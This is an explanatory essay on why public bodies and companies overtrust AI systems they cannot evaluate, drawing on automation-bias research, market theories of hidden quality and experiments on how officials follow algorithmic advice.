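# How organizations overtrust AI systems they cannot evaluate

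## What it means for an organization to overtrust an AI system

Public bodies, hospitals and companies now use many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they did not build. A benefits office buys software that ranks claims by fraud risk, a hospital buys software that estimates which patients will get worse, and a city council pays for a chatbot that drafts letters. The vendor knows how it built and tested the product. The *deploying organization*, the one using the system in its work, often employs nobody who could repeat those tests or recognize a wrong answer. It still has to decide how much to rely on the system's output, and it overtrusts the system when it relies on that output too much.

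This situation is common in local government. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services and heard about unprepared staff and councils "at the mercy of vendors". They also cite a 2025 Local Government Association report that 95% of UK councils were using or exploring generative AI.

### The vocabulary

The terms predate current AI systems and come from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. They observed that false alarms commonly lead to disuse. They used *abuse* to describe designers and managers automating a task without regard for the people who work alongside the machine, and argued that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. This early work therefore already included the idea that management can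 cause an operator's overreliance.

The idea of matching trust to capability comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See treat reliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

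They also noted that trust can be right on average and still be inadequate. Trust has good *resolution* if it differs between more and less capable automation, and good *specificity* if it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole product. A benefits office has a specificity problem if it holds one overall opinion of software that handles wage records well and household composition badly, even if that opinion is right on average.

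An organization has no attitude that anyone could measure with a questionnaire. It has rules, budgets and habits, so at this level the definitions have to concern conduct:

- *Reliance* is how far an organization acts on a system's outputs without checking them. A benefits office that stops payment on every claim its software flags, before anyone opens the file, relies on the software heavily.
- *Overtrust* is reliance greater than the system's actual reliability on the task justifies. The office overtrusts its software if half of those stopped claims are valid and a caseworker with the file open would have seen it.
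- *Calibrated reliance* rises and falls with how reliable the system actually is. The office acts at once on flags for duplicate claims, where the software is nearly always right, and sends flags for undeclared partners to a caseworker, because there it is often wrong.
- *Evaluation capacity* is the staff, data, access and authority an organization needs to find out how often a system is wrong, and on which cases. The office has it if an analyst can draw 200 old flags, get caseworkers to decide those claims afresh without seeing the flag, and have the software switched off if the result is bad.

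Buying a good model does not give an organization the ability to evaluate it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system, one estimating children's body measurements from photographs and the other looking for signs of learning risk in recordings of children reading aloud. Both worked well enough technically, but neither reached broad use. For the speech system, internal reviewers wanted validation against the existing screening practice, limits on who could see the scores, and a route for referring children to qualified staff. The institution limited its reliance on the system until it could check it, which too few organizations do.

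### The caseworker and the institution

A caseworker who accepts a bad recommendation from an AI system makes one mistake. Psychologists have studied such mistakes mostly as automation bias, a person's tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. An organization, by contrast, decides in advance how much every caseworker will rely on the system.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without a human command. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said the training favored rote drill over judgment. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track and warned in its training material that components fail. In 2003, Patriot was involved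 in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved misidentified coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of these incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the wrong target. The comparison is not a controlled test, and other differences between the services could matter. But it shows that organizations can rely on very similar systems to very different degrees, and that giving a human the final say may add little protection.

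### Six points at which an organization sets reliance

Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that government agencies buy machine-learning systems much as they buy other goods, and so accept policy choices that the vendor has made for them. The vendor usually knows far more about the product than the buyer does. When an organization buys an AI system, overtrust means taking the vendor's accuracy figure as a description of the buyer's own cases. Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, in sentencing. A report to the state had stressed the need for *local validation*, a test on Wisconsin's own population, but the state had not completed one. Reliance can also begin without a purchase. Lyu and colleagues heard of council staff secretly putting case notes into ChatGPT.

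A risk score has no effect until someone sets the threshold at which a payment stops or an investigator calls. With a lower threshold, an agency catches more fraud but also accuses more honest people. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, agencies mostly have no input into that balance. An organization overtrusts the system when it leaves the vendor's threshold unchanged or treats a flag as proof. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture disqualified several groceries serving East African Muslims from the food stamp program after a system flagged large purchases made minutes apart and totals in even dollars as suspicious. The customers often shopped in groups, bought a lot at once because they lacked transport, and ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound.

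**Mandatory use.** An organization may let staff consult a system, require them to consult it, or require them to follow it unless they can justify doing otherwise. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 case in 100, partly because they feared trouble with their supervisors if a decision later looked wrong. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. Overtrust takes this form wherever clerks face extra effort and risk for disagreeing with a system but none for agreeing, even if they don't trust it themselves.

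AlgorithmWatch attributes the Polish figure mainly to clerks having no time to consider decisions in detail. Workload alone can force an office to rely on a system, regardless of its staff's psychology. Suppose a caseworker receives 60 recommendations in a seven-hour day and a proper check takes half an hour. The caseworker can check 14, so the office relies on the system for the other 46, more than three quarters of the total, even if its policy requires human oversight. Legara and colleagues list qualified reviewers and clear authority to override among the conditions for deployment, and warn that without them human review becomes nominal.

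*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends that organizations periodically reassess how they rely on AI systems as those systems evolve or scale. An organization that overtrusts its system counts what is easy to count, such as claims processed or hours saved, and takes a lack of complaints to mean a lack of errors. But claimants who may appeal when their payments stop have little reason to report being overpaid. To find both kinds of error, the organization needs someone to decide a sample of cases independently of the system.

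An organization can keep relying on an AI system after the reasons for doing so have gone, because the contract is still running or because nobody remembers how to do the work without it. The clearest sign of overtrust is that no one has written down what result would lead the organization to stop using the system. Without such a rule, it has to wait for outside pressure to end the use. GISWatch, a report series on digital rights, presents the end of Poland's profiling of unemployed people, after about five years, as a successful human rights intervention.

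### Three kinds of system and their errors

How hard it is to notice overtrust depends on what the organization has bought.

A system of *fixed rules* applies steps that people wrote down. The Polish profiling, for example, gave each entry between 0 and 8 points and used the total to decide the profile. A question about the main obstacle to finding work offered 22 preset answers, so a person with some other obstacle got a wrong entry. An error in such a system gives everyone with the same facts the same wrong result, which can do great harm at scale. But one person can find the fault by working through a single case by hand and checking it against the law.

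A *statistical risk score* uses past cases to estimate how likely something is, for example that a claimant has hidden income. A single case shows almost nothing about whether the score is accurate. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same prediction, that the borrower will probably repay. One borrower repays and the other defaults, but the prediction was equally good in both cases. An analyst can find errors in a score only by comparing predictions with outcomes across many cases, and group by group, since a good average can hide a bad result for a minority. Even the outcomes may mislead, because they may not measure what the score is meant to predict. COMPAS-type tools aim to predict reoffending, but Mulligan and Bamberger point out that the available data record arrests, which also reflect where the police patrol.

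*Generative models*, the kind behind ChatGPT, write text, such as a summary of a case file, a letter, or an answer about entitlements. The text can be fluent and still give a wrong date, cite a rule that does not exist, or omit a medical condition from a summary. The same request can produce a sound text one time and a faulty one the next, so a single successful trial shows little. A reader can catch a false statement by checking the source. Fok and Weld argue that an AI system's explanations improve decisions only so far as they let a person verify the answer. A passage from a trusted document does that for a question of fact, but it does not reveal an omission. To notice what a summary leaves out, a caseworker has to read the file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

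### Why high reliance is not yet overtrust

It is tempting to take the Polish figure, with clerks accepting more than 99 results in 100, as a measurement of overtrust. It isn't one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr(the person follows the AI, given that the AI and the person's own judgment differ)

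Cases where a clerk and the system agree are excluded because they don't show whether one followed the other. The override rate doesn't record what the clerks would have decided alone. AlgorithmWatch's account of hurried and nervous clerks makes real deference likely, but the evidence for it is the clerks' reasons for not overriding the system, not the override rate.

Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, so a high γ alone does not establish it. The ideal decision-maker sees both the human's and the AI's recommendations and picks whichever has the better expected payoff in each case. They divide the loss relative to this ideal into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. The two losses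 need different remedies. Telling caseworkers to be more skeptical may change how often they override the AI without improving their ability to pick the right cases.

Researchers disagree about when reliance on an AI system is appropriate. Under a common definition, it is appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, takes this view and holds that people who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an unsure person should follow the AI, and the rare error does not make that a bad policy. Their view is more useful for organizations, because buying a system or setting a threshold is a policy decision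 and has to be judged by what one could expect beforehand. However, an organization that cannot evaluate a system does not know what to expect from it, so it will have difficulty applying this standard too.

To judge whether an organization overtrusts an AI system, we need to know the system's error rate, the error rate of whatever would replace it, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

| | Valid claims stopped | Invalid claims paid | Total errors |
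|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| System alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If all mistakes are equally bad, following the system on every claim is better than leaving the decisions to caseworkers. But if stopping a valid claim does five times the harm of paying an invalid one, since a family may miss its rent, the system's errors weigh 80 × 5 + 20 = 420 and the caseworkers' weigh 30 × 5 + 120 = 270. Following the system on every claim is then overtrust, as it is whenever a wrongful stop counts for more than twice a wrongful payment. Someone in the office has to choose that ratio, because measuring the software cannot supply it. A calibrated office might well accept the system's advice to pay and send its advice to stop to a caseworker.

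The table also shows the opposite failure, *underuse*, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. If the two mistakes were equally bad, an office that ignored the system out of caution would make 50 extra errors in every 1,000 claims. Underuse can be deadly too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian ships, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

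## Theories of why organizations rely on what they cannot check

An office needs error rates to tell whether it relies too much on an AI system, and most offices do not have them. Economists and organization theorists have studied buyers who cannot judge what they are buying for more than fifty years, usually in the context of used cars, repair shops or industrial laboratories. Their theories identify mechanisms that could lead an organization to overtrust an AI system, but they cannot show how often this happens. The most famous of these theories, taken literally, predicts that organizations will trust such systems too little.

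### Sellers who know more than buyers

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined a market where car owners know the quality of their cars and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

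A vendor that tests its fraud software on many populations and fixes the problems it finds has higher costs than one that doesn't. If councils can't see the difference, both vendors get the same price, and the careful one may not cover its costs. In Akerlof's account, a seller who supplies good quality raises the average for the whole group of sellers, so most of the reward goes to the group and very little to that seller.

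The buyers in Akerlof's model do not overtrust, because they know the average quality at each price and stop buying when it is too low. Public bodies have not stopped buying AI. For the theory to explain overtrust, buyers must also misjudge how common the bad products are.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) asked 330 online participants to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a "lemon" 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, and participants had to work out the number from experience. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own.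 A system picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time with three lemons and 22.5% with nine.

Participants who saw either no information about quality or only an accuracy label delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons and still about 33% when there were nine. They overestimated the number of lemons in the good pool and underestimated it in the bad ones. If organizations behave similarly, they will have a middling opinion of AI products in general, so they will overtrust them where most are poor and underuse them where most are good. The experiment differs from real procurement, though, because its lemons were right only 15% of the time, far worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, and real products seldom fail so blatantly.

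The accuracy label improved people's choice of system but hardly changed how often they delegated. A third of the lemons also carried a high-accuracy label, so the label's reliability depended on how many lemons were in the pool. A system with the label had an 87.5% chance of being good when there were three lemons, but only a 25% chance when there were nine. A buyer who does not know how common bad products are therefore cannot tell how much to rely on a good test score.

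### Quality that stays hidden after use

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence goods* for goods whose quality stays unclear even after use. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine by drinking it, but a driver whose car runs again still cannot tell whether the garage needed to replace the part. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, an expert seller can exploit this by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for work it never did.

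An AI vendor does too much when it sells a complex model where a simple one would be as accurate. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Procurement Checklists* that simple models can match complex ones in many uses, including some in health and criminal justice. A purchasing officer who doesn't know this may accept a vendor's assurance that its product is too complicated to explain. It is harder to notice when a vendor has done too little, because a benefits office, for example, gets its weekly list of suspicious claims whether the software is good or bad, and stopping those claims saves money either way.

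In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, such a market can still work if customers can verify what the seller did, or if the seller is liable for an inadequate result. The model also assumes that customers are alike and that it is expensive to have one expert diagnose the problem and another fix it. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested this in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Liability made trade much more efficient, but verification made little difference, as did letting customers recognize sellers from earlier rounds. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability, sellers frequently supplied less than the customer needed.

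A council that invites competing bids for an AI system may get a lower price without getting a better system. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) ran simulations in which language models played both the experts and their customers, and competition did not appear to discipline the experts. However, simulations of language models trading with each other are weak evidence about procurement departments.

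Customers who know more seem to fare better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

### Knowledge needed to judge knowledge

It is difficult for a council to acquire the knowledge that might protect it as a buyer, for reasons Cohen and Levinthal (1990) explain in *Absorptive Capacity*. They define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. In an experiment they mention, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning it as their first programming language.

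Firms often acquire absorptive capacity as a by-product of their own research or manufacturing. An organization that buys finished AI systems does not acquire it this way. Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm that does not invest in a field early may find it hard to build a capability there later, because each thing it fails to learn makes the next one harder to recognize. For example, a council that never learned the statistics behind its first risk score would struggle to evaluate the language model that replaces it.

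Hiring one expert may not be enough. Cohen and Levinthal use the term *gatekeeper* for someone who monitors outside developments and translates them for colleagues. They argue that the colleagues need some background of their own to use what the gatekeeper tells them. Zick and colleagues give an example of what people without that background could miss. A score for the risk of reoffending can be wrong equally often for Black and white defendants, yet wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. An official who asks only whether the score is equally accurate for both groups will correctly be told that it is, and could miss the difference in the errors.

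Governments have tried to help officials who cannot evaluate AI systems by giving them procurement checklists. Zick and colleagues compare these to pilots' checklists, which make a trained pilot safer but do not enable a passenger to fly the plane. They asked a machine-learning group at Harvard to look for ways around one of the checklists, and most of the ways it found involved reading a requirement narrowly while still complying with the text. Agencies that know little about AI may also not realize that they have something to ask an expert about. Officials in governments with expert units ready to help told Zick and colleagues that it was hard to get agencies to ask.

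This theory doesn't fully explain overtrust, however. Cohen and Levinthal wanted to explain why some firms miss valuable innovations, and an organization that can't judge AI should miss good systems as readily as it accepts bad ones. Ignorance alone makes an organization's reliance erratic, so something else must cause it to rely on AI too much.

### Errors that nobody reports

The most likely explanation is that organizations hear about some kinds of error and not others. Suppose an office uses an AI system to screen 1,000 grant applications. The system approves 700 applicants, 35 of whom are ineligible, and rejects 300, 90 of whom are eligible. The office later audits the people it paid and finds the 35. It does not audit the people it rejected, and few of them know the rules well enough to complain. The office therefore counts 35 errors when there were 125.

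To improve the system, the office sets a stricter threshold. The system now approves 600 applicants, 10 of whom are ineligible, and rejects 400, 165 of whom are eligible. The errors the office can see have fallen from 35 to 10, but total errors have risen from 125 to 175. Conscientious managers who judge the system by the errors they can see will conclude that it has become more reliable, and will rely on it more.

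Sometimes an organization does get evidence about how well a system works, but the system itself has distorted that evidence. Zick and colleagues describe an algorithm that allocates health resources by predicting how much care each person will use, as a stand-in for how ill they are. People who have had trouble getting care have used little of it, so the algorithm gives them less. They then continue to use little care, so the algorithm's predictions keep turning out to be accurate.

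Good feedback does not guarantee learning either. Erlei and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it had been right, but the participants' estimates of how many systems were lemons did not significantly improve over 30 rounds. Most offices get much less feedback, and get it later.

### When a check pays

An office with poor feedback can still check outputs before acting on them. A check pays only if:

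detection rate × error probability × cost of an error > cost of the check

The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that reviewers notice when they check. Suppose an error costs €2,000 and checking a case costs €40. If reviewers catch every error, checking saves money when the system is wrong in more than 2% of cases, since 2% of €2,000 is €40. At a detection rate of 25%, that threshold rises to 8%.

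An office with weak reviewers has good reason to check less. At an error rate of 5%, a check saves €100 on average if the reviewer is perfect, but €25 if the reviewer is weak, which is less than the check costs. People seem to behave somewhat like this. Among the users interviewed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter decided whether to verify a language model's output based on the possible consequences of an error, and 11% did not verify at all. Most of those who didn't verify appeared to lack the expertise to do so.

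The rule does not show that the office with weak reviewers relies on its system to the right degree, because it takes the detection rate as given and an organization can change that rate. With 10,000 cases a year and a 5% error rate, perfect reviewers would save €600,000 a year after the cost of the checks, compared with no checking. An office that declines to train its staff because checking "doesn't pay" keeps its detection rate low, which is the reason checking doesn't pay.

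The result also depends on whose costs the office counts. If the office stops a family's benefit by mistake, the family may lose €2,000, while the office loses perhaps €300 in staff time on the appeal. If the office counts only its own loss, checking saves money only when the error rate is above 13% with perfect reviewers, or above 53% with the weak ones. Its managers can then follow the rule correctly and still leave nearly everything unchecked.

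### The testing trap

The checking rule requires an error probability, and the natural way for an office to estimate one is to have staff review a sample of its own cases. The estimate can be far too low if reviewers miss errors. Suppose the vendor claims 95% accuracy, the true error rate is 20%, and reviewers notice a quarter of errors. They will report errors in 5% of cases, which appears to confirm the vendor's false claim even though the office followed recommended practice.

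The reviewers' figure is the true error rate multiplied by the detection rate, and very different systems can produce the same figure:

| True error rate | Detection rate | Errors the office observes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

If reviewers never mistake a correct output for a wrong one, the error rate they observe is a minimum, but organizations tend to read it as an estimate. Reviewers with less expertise miss more errors, so the organizations least able to evaluate a system get the most reassuring test results. This is a stronger reason to expect overtrust than ignorance alone.

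The trap distorts decisions about buying, keeping or extending the system, because those depend on the errors that get past the reviewers. Here, such errors affect 15% of cases and cost an average of €300 for every case the office handles. The trap does not distort the decision whether to keep checking, because the first two terms of the checking rule, multiplied together, equal the 5% that the office observes. Each check therefore saves an average of €100 and costs €40.

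An office that relies on reviewers to measure its software's error rate has to test the reviewers too. It can slip 40 outputs that it knows to be wrong into their work. If they catch 10, they detect about a quarter of errors, so an observed error rate of 5% suggests a true rate of about 20%. But the planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, so somebody has to know what those look like.

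It is also easy to read too much into a sample with no errors. Under the statistical *rule of three*, if an event never occurs in *n* randomly chosen cases, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Sixty error-free cases therefore put the error rate below about 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of 60 error-free cases in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, which is low enough to rule out a 5% rate for most purposes.

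At €40 a check, those 60 cases cost €2,400, not much more than a single error. But the rule holds only if reviewers notice the errors in the cases they check. If they notice only a quarter of them, 60 clean cases show only that the true error rate is below about 20%, and the office needs 240 clean cases to lower that limit to 5%. The sample also reveals little about small groups. If six of the 60 cases concern self-employed people, all six could come out clean even if the system were wrong about a third of the self-employed.

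### Medicines, aircraft and AI systems

One objection to these theories is that organizations constantly rely on things they cannot test, and are right to. A hospital doesn't repeat the trials of the medicines it gives its patients. It can rely on a regulator that examined the trials, on a manufacturer that patients can sue, and on the company's wish to protect its name. Akerlof himself listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. If every council had to test every AI system it bought, hundreds of them would pay for the same work, and most would do it worse than a single specialist body. On this view, an organization that cannot evaluate AI systems doesn't overtrust them as long as it trusts the right institutions.

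This is correct as a point about the division of labor. The case for testing AI locally therefore depends on whether comparable institutions vouch for AI systems, which they currently do only in part.

Certification works if an organization uses the same product that was tested, under similar conditions. But a vendor can update an AI system after the test, and the cases it handles can change too. Zick and colleagues point out that if new guidelines lower the recommended age for cancer screening, software that detects tumors will start to receive images of younger patients, unlike the images it learned from. Certification also depends on who sets the standard, and the blog post *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* warns that AI companies could largely end up writing the benchmarks for their own products.

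Liability had the largest effect in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, but it works only if someone can show that a product failed. Investigators can examine the wreckage of a crashed aircraft, whereas an AI system that wrongly rejects an applicant leaves only a file with a plausible reason in it. Reputation also depends on visible failure. Akerlof noted that a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, but a council that never learns of its wrongful rejections doesn't know it has a reason to stop buying.

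Defenders of the analogy with medicine can reasonably point to clinical trials. Patients and doctors often can't tell whether a medicine helped, so trials follow everyone who takes part, including those who do not get the drug. A central body could do the same for AI by having experts independently decide a random sample of cases, including rejected applicants. An organization could then rely on the result without being able to reproduce it, provided that its own cases resembled those in the trial. That resemblance is plausible for software that reads typed forms, which look much alike everywhere, but less so for a fraud score, because household types, local employers and caseworkers' habits differ from one city to the next.

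### When the reviewer is wrong

The only mistake reviewers have made in these examples so far is missing errors. Real reviewers also overrule correct outputs, and this matters more as models improve.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With access to the web and programming tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every such case, the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution.

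For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers re-examined six widely used physics tests. On the three tests drawn from public sources, they reviewed 152 apparent failures by the model GPT-5.6 Sol. They attributed 148 to faulty questions, reference solutions or grading, and four to the model. One automatic grader had given no credit for an answer that was algebraically identical to the official one. The reviewers checked only apparent failures on these three tests, so they could not have found wrong answers that the graders had passed. Even so, anyone who took the original scores at face value would have badly underestimated the model.

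Physics is a favorable case because experts who disagree can redo the calculation until they find the mistake, whereas a dispute over whether two people share a household may not be resolvable that way. These results also do not justify trusting AI systems in general. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, two other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21 of the 50 problems with the same kind of access. A buyer who cannot evaluate models does not know whether it has bought a reliable one.

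People also underuse systems they know to be good. Erlei and colleagues gave one group of participants full information, so they could identify with certainty the system that was right 90% of the time. These participants still delegated only 58% of their decisions, and lost the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30. The researchers suggest overconfidence and a wish to stay in control as possible reasons.

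False corrections can make human review harmful even if it takes no time or money. For example, if a system is wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000, reviewers who catch a quarter of its errors and wrongly overturn 5% of its correct outputs will fix 5 errors and introduce 49, raising the total from 20 to 64. Such reviewers reduce the number of errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 17% of cases.

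## Experiments on how officials respond to algorithmic advice

Researchers can test whether people defer to algorithms by giving them advice and varying its apparent source or whether it is correct. A careful set of Dutch tests, one of them on civil servants, found no special deference to algorithms. In other experiments, people ignored good advice at least as often as they accepted bad advice. Pilots and hospital staff, by contrast, have often deferred to automated systems that were wrong.

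### A school board in the Netherlands

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people to imagine sitting on the board of a Dutch high school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told about half the participants that the scores came from a machine-learning algorithm, and told the rest that they came from human consultants. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

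The teachers' scores always conflicted with their written evaluations. One teacher scored 4 and the others 6 and 8, but the lowest scorer never had the worst written evaluation. The researchers had in mind the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record. Ordinary citizens were realistic participants because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

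Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias as following the algorithm's score more often than an identical score from consultants. Participants followed the score by dismissing the teacher who scored 4.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

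Among the 1,509 citizens combined, the figures were 11.1% and 10.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could have missed a real difference of one or two points, since they estimated that they could detect one of about five points. Among the civil servants, the difference was statistically significant but in the opposite direction from the one expected.

This is good evidence that labeling advice as algorithmic does not make people more likely to follow it. It is weaker evidence about overtrust, because staff could trust an algorithm no more than a consultant and still trust both too much. The task also had no right answer. If the scores were 95% accurate, people who rejected them nine times in ten may have been making a mistake, depending on how good the personnel officer's judgment was.

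### Advice that fits a stereotype

The March 2020 and February 2021 experiments also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the Moroccan surname El Amrani instead of a Dutch one. The researchers analyzed only participants of Dutch descent. Among 792 citizens, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Among 1,203 civil servants the pattern reversed, with 5.0% dismissing her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one.

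The result for citizens is fragile. It is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 on a two-sided test). Most of the difference also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%, while in the algorithm group they were 11.6% and 10.6%. The sample was too small to show that the effect really differed between the two groups, so the experiment doesn't establish that algorithms reduce the bias, but it also offers little direct evidence that people apply the bias to algorithms.

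Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants behaved differently because of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal led the government to resign weeks before the third experiment, and a third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which is not a significant difference. If half of them received each kind of advice, the published totals imply that the figures for everyone else were about 4% and 8.5%. The distrust of algorithms was therefore concentrated among people who knew something about their use in government, as we would expect if the scandal caused it.

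However, people who follow such news may have been skeptical before the scandal, and a comparison of 498 people can easily miss a modest difference. The check also does not address the stereotype result. The civil servants may have guessed the purpose of the test and wanted to look fair, especially as their invitation came from a panel linked to the government. Their professional training may have mattered too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider both possibilities and find the scandal a more plausible explanation. But they tested no civil servants before the scandal and no citizens after it, so they cannot separate its effect from that of the job.

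If the scandal was the cause, it made the civil servants less trusting without making them better at judging which algorithms to trust. They had learned that one tax algorithm was bad, and they discounted an unrelated school algorithm that came with a claim of 95% accuracy. In an organization whose staff respond this way, trust in software will rise and fall with the news, regardless of the software's quality.

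### Whether a little knowledge is worse than none

Organizations that cannot test a system often send their staff on a short AI course instead. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) suggests that people who know a little about AI trust it more than people who know nothing, which would make such courses a bad idea. The researchers showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, participants then received a randomly right or wrong recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with it.

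In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with no background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

But some of those changes corrected a wrong first answer, so the rise from 20% to 25% doesn't show that a little knowledge is harmful.

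The fall at the upper end is also less secure than it looks. The model expresses the logarithm of the odds of switching as a curve, and the part that depends on the background score *b* is:

1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

This curve peaks at *b* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, but three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31. The 16% figure is for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The raw switching rates also peak near the average score and then fall, so the pattern may be real, but the sample included few people with enough background to test it.

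*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a later experiment that measured how often people followed wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice themselves. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these trials and the others in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Background in AI did not significantly predict the error.

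The cadets also paid attention to evidence about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Members of the public, the comparison group, barely distinguished between the two. Military training may explain these results, but so may the timing, since the cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, or the cadets' expectation that they will use such systems in combat. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

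A council therefore has no strong reason to expect that an introductory course will make its staff either more gullible or better at spotting errors.

### When adding a person makes decisions worse

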